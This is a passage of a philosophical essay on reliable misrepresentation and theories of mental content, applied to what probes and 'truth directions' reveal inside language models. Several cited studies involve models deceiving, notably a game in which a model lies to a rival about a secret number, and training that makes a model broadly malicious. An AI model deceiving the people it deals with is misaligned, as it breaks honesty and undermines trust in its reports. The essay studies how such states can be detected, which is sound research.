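Reliable misrepresentation differs from hallucination, which doesn't occur reliably in response to the same things, and from illusion, which is an exception in a system that is mostly right. A system can reliably misrepresent and still work very well. Someone whose car always looks red can find it in a car park by looking for red, even if no car is red. If sugary things taste sweet and many toxic things taste bitter, people can choose the right food even if nothing is really sweet or bitter. In cases like these, which Mendelovici calls clean cases, the states would be useful, would have a strong causal connection with what they track, and would persist over generations.

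These theories do not allow a clear case in which a state represents one property while tracking another. If colour experience helped people's ancestors by tracking how surfaces reflect light, a theory based on selection implies that it represents this reflectance, and represents it correctly. A change in the surroundings could create an exception. Suppose that objects used to have colours and then lost them. Present experiences might still represent the lost colours, but they would remain useful because they track reflectance, and in later generations they would come to represent reflectance instead. Fodor's theory has a similar result. For an experience to mean "red", the connection between reflectance and the experience would have to depend on a connection between redness and the experience. If nothing is red, redness never causes the experience, while reflectance regularly does, so the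 dependence seems to be missing.

Mendelovici gives two reasons for thinking that this matters. One concerns explanation. A person can recognize a dictionary in a dark room by how heavy it feels, but she may also infer that it would be hard to lift on the moon. Perhaps the feeling tracks a relation between the book and the Earth but represents heaviness as intrinsic, a property the book has by itself. Its reliability would then explain why she recognizes the book, and its falsity would explain her mistake about the moon. The second reason is that these theories make it too easy to prove that colours exist:

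1. People have experiences of redness.
2. Some of these experiences occur in conditions of the kind that made them useful.
3. If the theory is correct, it follows from 1 and 2 that some things are red.

This argument would settle whether colours exist without anyone examining the surface of a coloured object, such as a tomato. Normally, people find out whether something exists by looking for it or for signs of it, as when they look for Bigfoot's footprints.

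Artiga (2014), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, defends Millikan's kind of theory. The theory allows a state to be wrong most of the time, as with the beavers' splash or the alarm that makes a cockroach run from a rush of air. It even allows a state to be wrong throughout an animal's life. If a toad grows up in a laboratory where every small moving thing is a food pellet, Artiga thinks it will misrepresent pellets as flies until it dies. The theory excludes only cases in which a state represents one property but a different property explains why selection favoured the state over many generations. Since the theory holds that a state represents whatever explains its selection, Artiga regards this exclusion as "just a different way of stating the theory".

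Artiga also sees nothing wrong with drawing conclusions about the world from what a state represents. For example, some psychologists think that people have an evolved fear of spiders. Critics object that only 0.1% of the 35,000 kinds of spider are poisonous, too few for such a fear to have been much use. Both sides assume that if the fear evolved, there must have been enough dangerous spiders in the past. Introspection can't show what property an experience of red represents, so the argument for colours still needs empirical research. If colour experiences turned out never to have tracked anything, Artiga would conclude that they represent nothing and so don't misrepresent anything.

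Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, accepts one of Artiga's corrections and now requires that a reliable misrepresentation be false every time, not just most of the time. She denies that a consequence becomes acceptable because it follows directly from a theory. A theory might say, for example, that a person imagines something if and only if it is true. It would follow that if someone imagines rain tomorrow, it will rain tomorrow. A defender of the theory could restate this as the trivial truth "If it rains tomorrow, it will rain tomorrow", but that would not make imagining rain a good way to forecast the weather. In the same way, Artiga can restate the claim about colours as the claim that whatever explains the selection of colour vision must once have existed. No one would dispute the restated claim, but only someone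 who already accepts the theory will think it equivalent to the original.

That reply seems right, but the examples count less against tracking theories than the general argument does. A tracking theorist can say that the feeling of heaviness correctly represents how hard the book is to lift here, and that the mistake about the moon comes from a separate false belief about weight. Mendelovici acknowledges that other explanations are possible, and insists only that a theory of content should not rule hers out in advance. Artiga's suggestion that colour experiences might represent nothing doesn't fit the case Mendelovici describes, in which they track reflectance. A tracking theory implies that those experiences represent reflectance and are usually true.

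The disagreement therefore depends on whether anything besides tracking can show what a state represents. Mendelovici mentions introspection, behaviour and neurological data. Introspection gives her some support, because red looks like a simple feature of the tomato's surface and not like a tendency to reflect some wavelengths more than others. But water doesn't look like H₂O either, and people who had never heard of hydrogen could still see and think about water.

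## What the states of artificial neural networks represent

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit computes a number, called its activation, from the activations of other units. Numbers called weights determine how strongly one unit affects another, and a training program adjusts them until the network does its task well. A pattern of activation is an internal state, much like the firing of a toad's brain cells, so the same question arises about what it represents. Researchers have an advantage with networks because they can record every activation and change any of them, which nobody can do with a brain.

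### Reading activations and changing them

Chalmers (2025) says in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that most theories of content rely on an information condition, a use condition or both. Under the information condition, an internal state represents what it correlates with in the relevant circumstances, such as training. Under the use condition, it represents whatever it leads the system to deal with. Each condition matches a method that researchers already use on networks.

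To test for information about cats, researchers show a network pictures with and without cats and record the activations in one layer. They train a separate classifier, called a probe, to tell from those activations alone which pictures contained a cat. A typical probe multiplies each activation by a fixed number, adds up the results and classifies the picture as containing a cat if the total is high enough. The multipliers define a direction in the space of possible activations, so researchers speak of a "truth direction" when a probe sorts true statements from false ones.

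To test whether a network uses the information in its activations, researchers change the activations and see what the network does. They have applied both this method and probing to a network that learned Othello from records of moves. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, report that probes identified what was on the squares with an error rate of 1.7%. Researchers then altered the activations for a black tile on one square to match those for a white tile. Chalmers explains that the network made moves that suited the altered board.

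A successful probe does not settle what R represents, because R correlates with many things at once. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give the example of a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one. The cell carries information about an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and an element of a texture, and correlation alone does not determine which of these it represents. If R represented whatever it correlated with, it could also never misrepresent anything. Furthermore, a probe can find information that the network never uses. Baker and colleagues point out that a simple probe shows at most that information is in a form that later layers could use.

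Interventions can show that R affects behaviour, but they also leave more than one possible content for R. For example, philosophers disagree about whether a toad's state means "food" or "small, elongated and moving", but both sides accept that electrical stimulation makes the toad snap.

### Harding's criteria

In 2023 Jacqueline Harding combined the two conditions and added another. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, restate her proposal. R represents a property P in a given task if:

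1. R bears information about P;
2. the system uses that information to perform the task; and
3. R could misrepresent P.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for beliefs in language models. Accuracy and use correspond to Harding's first two criteria. They add coherence, which requires R to be consistent across logically related statements, and uniformity, which requires R to work the same way across subjects. They consider a separate misrepresentation criterion redundant for their purposes. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, also drops that criterion and objects to tying representation to a particular task, because claims tied to one task are less general and so explain less.

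Misrepresentation is hard to use as a test, because researchers can tell whether an occurrence of R is an error only if they already know what R represents. Chalmers more plausibly treats the possibility of error as something a good theory of content must allow for, rather than something that helps determine content.

### A state that follows popular belief

Suppose a probe finds a state R in a language model that seems to detect true statements. The researchers test it on 1,000 statements, half of them true. Most true statements are widely believed and most false ones are not, so truth and popularity agree on 950 of them:

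| | Widely believed | Not widely believed |
|---|---|---|
| True | 475 | 25 |
| False | 25 | 475 |

If R occurs for every widely believed statement and no others, it is right about the truth of 475 + 475 statements, or 95%. A state that responds to truth but fails at random 5% of the time gets the same score. But on the 50 statements where truth and popularity disagree, the state that follows popularity gets none right, while the one that follows truth gets about 47.

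None of the main theorists discusses this example, but their theories have fairly clear implications for it. P(true given R) is 0.95 and P(widely believed given R) is 1, so in Dretske's strict sense R carries information only about popularity, unless the channel conditions exclude the 50 exceptions. Forward reliability gives the same answer. True statements cause R only by being popular, so in Fodor's terms the connection between truth and R depends on the connection between popularity and R, and not the reverse. Neander's counterfactual test also points to popularity, since a statement would still have caused R if it had been popular but false, but not if it had been true but unpopular. Rupert's theory may give R no content, since neither truth nor popularity looks like a natural kind.

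Millikan's and Shea's theories depend on how R contributed to success during training.

| Theory | What R represents | Is R wrong about a popular falsehood? |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske, Usher, Eliasmith, Fodor, Neander | Widely believed | No |
| Millikan, Shea, if training rewarded predicting what people write | Widely believed | No |
| Millikan, Shea, if training rewarded answers for being true | True | Yes |

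People write what they believe, so a claim's popularity directly explains a network's success at predicting their writing. The claim's truth explains that success only because people mostly believe truths. If training instead rewarded true answers, truth would directly explain the network's success, and popularity would be a proxy for truth.

Testing R on the 50 exceptions would therefore show what R responds to, but that settles R's content only for the theories in the first row. For the others, researchers also need to know what training rewarded and what later layers do with R. They could switch R on for an unpopular statement and ask the model whether the statement is true and whether most people believe it. If the model uses R as a sign of truth, the first answer should change more than the second.

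The example is simplified, but Bao and colleagues (2025) raise the same worry in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They warn that truth probes may measure something other than truth, since language models learn largely by imitating text that people wrote.

### What "truth" directions follow

A probe trained only on cases where two properties agree cannot show which of them it has found. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows this with a game in which a model should tell an ally a secret number, 0 or 1, and tell a rival the opposite. With allies, the true number and the required answer are always the same. Jayabahu scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score near 0 means the ranking is almost perfectly reversed. In one model that always deceived rivals,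 a probe fitted only to conversations with allies scored 0.006 for truth in conversations with rivals. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. The information about the true number was therefore present even when the model deceived rivals, although the model may simply have kept a copy of it from the prompt.

A probe trained to detect truth can also end up detecting a simpler property that correlates with it. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10 of a 32-layer model, the probes were almost perfect on the original kind but had an AUROC near 0 on the negated kind, as one would expect if they detected whether the city and country belong together. Probes trained the same way on the middle layers worked for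 both kinds. Haller and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, found that probes scoring between 0.75 and 0.98 got steadily worse as the phrasing moved away from what the model had seen in training.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the correctness of an answer from the model's judgement of it. Four models answered questions about mathematics and film actors, eight times per question. Lu chose a right and a wrong answer to each question that had both, and asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct. Lu kept only the confident judgements. The activations were taken from the end of each answer, before the model was asked to judge it.

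The important cases were right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. Lu took the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers in one subject and used this direction to rank answers in the other. A direction that followed correctness would rank the rejected right answers higher. In all eight comparisons it tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers higher, with scores from 0.567 to 0.874. Lu then estimated separate directions for judgement and correctness:

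| Direction, tested on the other subject | AUROC across eight comparisons |
|---|---|
| Judgement direction, for predicting judgement | 0.572 to 0.928 |
| Correctness direction, for predicting correctness | 0.167 to 0.441 |

Judgement and correctness are opposites in these cases, so a score below 0.5 for correctness means that the direction still tracked judgement more than correctness. The results come from selected disagreements in models with at most 14 billion weights, and Lu did not test whether changing activations along these directions affects what the models do.

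Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, reach a similar result by separating errors by their source. A model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it has learned a strong association between the two, while for an obscure person it may just guess a city. The researchers told these errors apart by blocking the flow of information from the person's name and measuring how much the output changed. In one model they found 1,406 association errors and 7,381 guesses. Methods for detecting errors from internal states scored 0.86 to 0.93 on the guesses but only 0.48 to 0.69 on the association errors. The researchers conclude that the states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned.

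These findings don't quite show that the states fail to represent truth, though they are often taken to. When a person mistakenly thinks that an answer is right, her belief still has the content that the answer is right, even though it follows her own judgement and not the facts. A state that represented truth but was sometimes wrong would behave the same way on Lu's conflict cases. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) interprets truth probes as measuring what a model believes, and reports that their scores predict when the model will take back an answer. The reversed results on negated sentences are different, because it is hard to count a state as a belief about truth if it treats "Paris is not in France" as true when the model has the information that Paris is in France.

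If truth directions follow belief, they should not simply follow whatever the model says. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this by having models play historical characters such as Darwin. They compared falsehoods that the character would have believed, such as that an aether carries light waves, with falsehoods on the same topics that he would have rejected. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, training a 70-billion-weight model on answers in character raised the falsehoods the character believed by only 0.05, although the model nearly always claimed to be the character. Training that made a model broadly malicious raised some falsehoods by 0.28, so training can change the scores. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may track how coherent or likely a statement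 is. The falsehoods the characters believed scored 0.43 after training, which suggests that they already scored well above the average falsehood before it. Once popular claims would do so if the probes partly tracked popularity.

*Not One Belief* (2026) found less stability in conversation. In one small model, a probe was fitted after the first answer and then left unchanged. As the user went on talking, the probe's output followed whichever answer the model kept.

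*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for a general truth direction. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, including empirical, logical and fictional truth, worked well on the others. They scored about 0.55, little better than chance, when the user had asked for dishonest statements or when the model changed its answer to please the user. A probe trained on all the cases together worked on all of them, so some general direction exists. But pushing activations along it slightly worsened the model's preference for correct answers, whereas pushing them along directions specific to one kind of truth improved it. The general direction therefore meets Harding's information condition but does not clearly meet the use condition.

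### What training selects for

A language model starts its training by predicting text. The training program shows it part of a passage, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After a vast number of repetitions, the network has its present dispositions because they, or earlier versions of them, reduced errors.

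Goldstein and Levinstein treat training as artificial selection that gives the weights functions. Cappelen and Dever (2024) also adapt teleosemantics to AI systems in *Making AI Intelligible*. This approach does not require a population of networks that reproduce. Training resembles the learning that Dretske described in 1988. If a state R occurs when a certain word is likely to come next, training strengthens the connection from R to that word. A trained network therefore has the kind of history that Swampman lacks.

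It is less clear what these functions are for. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that it is hard to find a function involving particular things in the world in a procedure that rewards only predicting missing words. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, describe one way such training could still produce a state that separates true statements from false ones. In their data, statements tended to occur with others of the same truth value. A small network first memorized individual facts and, much later, learned to separate true statements from false ones, which improved its predictions of what came next.

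This gives R a useful role, but R might represent either that the statement just made is true or that the text comes from an accurate source. The source's accuracy seems to explain the better predictions more directly, since the truth of one sentence helps to predict the next only as evidence of what the writer is like. Shea's test would then favour the second content.

Developers usually train models further after this stage. If people rate the answers, training rewards what the raters accept, which again differs from the truth when the raters are mistaken. Training rewards correct answers if a program checks the model's solutions to mathematical problems. A state that helps at both stages could acquire two functions and perhaps two contents. Garson accepts this sort of conflict for brains.

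Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, doubts that any of this explains how a network could come to represent something. Wu distinguishes a state that summarizes statistical patterns from one that the system uses in a way sensitive to what the state is about, and whose errors count as failures within the system's own organization. Wu argues that teleosemantics and its main rivals all assume at some point that the system already represents things. The argument identifies a gap in many accounts, but it seems too strong against those based on selected functions. One can describe how training strengthened a connection, and why the connection reduced errors, without assuming that any state in the network has content. Wu can reply that the resulting function is only one of statistical encoding. Whether it is more than that depends on what a state needs in order to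 have the function of responding to the world, and a language model seems to respond only to text.

### Text or the world behind it

The causal chain from coconuts to a language model runs through people and their writing:

coconuts → what people write → text given to the network → R

This is a new form of the distality problem. The text screens off the coconuts from R, just as a dog's look screens off the dog, so theories that choose the strongest statistical connection imply that R represents text. Goldstein and Levinstein hold that if representing consists in carrying information, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. That seems right, since text carries information about the world, but it doesn't explain why R should represent the coconuts rather than the text.

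Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known sceptical argument in 2020, which Williams (2025) retells in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages by an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually replies in place of one of the speakers. It can reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never encountered a coconut and cannot connect the signal with one. Bender and Koller think that a model trained only on text is in the same position.

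Defenders often answer that the structure inside a model matches the structure of the world. For example, the activations that "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" produce differ from one another in roughly the way the colours do. Williams objects that such matches count only if the network exploits them, as in Shea's theory. A match may be a coincidence, or it may exist only because the network's states match patterns in text that in turn match the world. People use words for similar colours in similar sentences, and this pattern explains a sentence-predicting network's success more directly than the colours do. Williams still thinks text-based models may represent the world, provided they perform tasks in which success depends on it.

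Grindrod reports that Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière take a similar view. They doubt that learning to predict words is enough to give a model functions that involve the world. But they suggest that a model may acquire such functions from examples in a prompt, or when its training text contains enough information for it to learn what counts as correct in some domain, such as the rules of a game.

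Othello fits this last suggestion well. The network received only lists of moves, but whether a move is legal depends on where the tiles are. Many different lists lead to the same position, so the board gives a simpler explanation of the network's success than a long disjunction of move lists would. Most subjects fit less well, because people write about coconuts that are absent, imaginary or misdescribed, and their sentences don't determine where any coconuts are.

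Theories that rely on many routes to one state can also use evidence from models that process images. Chalmers describes a pattern in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that occurs in response to both passages about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When researchers amplified the pattern, the model's output kept returning to the bridge. The passages and pictures have little in common except the bridge, just as the sight and sound of a rattlesnake have little in common except the snake. The evidence is mixed, since other bridges can also produce the pattern, and in another experiment a model processed "cheese" and "fromage" largely separately. As with the rat, the content could still be a disjunction of inputs unless something else rules that out.

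### Content as a causal variable

Geiger and colleagues propose that many internal states get their content from their place in an algorithm. In their example task, someone sees two pairs of things, such as two shapes and two faces, and has to answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. One could solve it by computing whether the shapes match (B1) and whether the faces match (B2), then checking whether B1 and B2 have the same value.

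A network performs this algorithm if its parts affect each other as the steps of the algorithm do. To test this, researchers look for a part of the network that corresponds to B2 and copy its activations from one run into another:

| | Shapes | Faces | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | Match | Don't match | No |
| Second run | Match | Match | Yes |
| First run, with B2 copied from the second | Match | Don't match | Yes, if the part plays B2's role |

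If such swaps change the answers as the algorithm predicts, the part represents whether the faces match. In a real network that had learned this task, researchers found no group of units that passed the test. They found parts that passed only when they described the activations along new directions, each combining many units.

The account assumes that the inputs and outputs already have content, so it cannot settle whether that content concerns text or the world. It also faces a new form of the disjunction problem. Suppose the network treats one unmatched pair of faces as a match. We could say that it follows the algorithm but misrepresents that pair. We could also describe a different algorithm that the network follows without error, with a step for "matching, or this particular pair". The second description fits the causal facts better. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the first may explain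 more because it is simpler, or because the larger system tends to correct the mistake.

A more general difficulty comes from a 2025 theorem by Sutter and colleagues. If researchers may match parts of a network to steps of an algorithm in any way, however complicated, then under mild conditions every network that solves a task follows every algorithm for solving it. The part that represents matching faces under one description might represent something else under another. Geiger and colleagues reply that the useful descriptions are those that predict what a network will do with new inputs. A network that has learned to compare the items in each pair should still succeed when arrows replace faces, as long as it can distinguish the arrows. This is a sensible way to choose between explanations, but Geiger and colleagues also say that good explanations depend on the aims of the people who want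 them. If content depends on those aims too, the account assumes content in order to explain it, which Fodor's restriction was meant to prevent.

### Why similar networks may not share a content

Large networks with different designs and training data often develop similar internal states. Researchers measure this by checking whether inputs that produce similar activations in one network also do so in another. For example, the activations for a dog and a wolf may be close together in both networks and far from those for a chair. Huh and colleagues found in 2024 that the resemblance grows as models improve, even between models of text and models of images. Their "Platonic representation hypothesis" is that models converge because they all increasingly approximate a single underlying reality.

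Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that resemblance between networks cannot establish what either of them represents. Two networks could both place dogs close to wolves because they track the animals, a certain look, or how people describe them. Similarly, two language models whose states tracked popular belief would sort the 1,000 statements identically, and both would classify the 25 popular falsehoods as true. Resemblance would be better evidence of shared content if the networks also used the matching states in the same way. Landau and Keren accept a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which networks converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data.

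Some of the reported resemblance may not be real. Gröger and colleagues proved in 2026 that larger models have more opportunities for accidental correlation, so they can seem more alike even if they have no more in common. When they corrected for this, many of the earlier effects disappeared. The resemblance that remained was more local, and they interpret it as convergence on structures that matter for particular tasks. Landau and Keren therefore recommend asking what the matching activations do for each network in a particular task.
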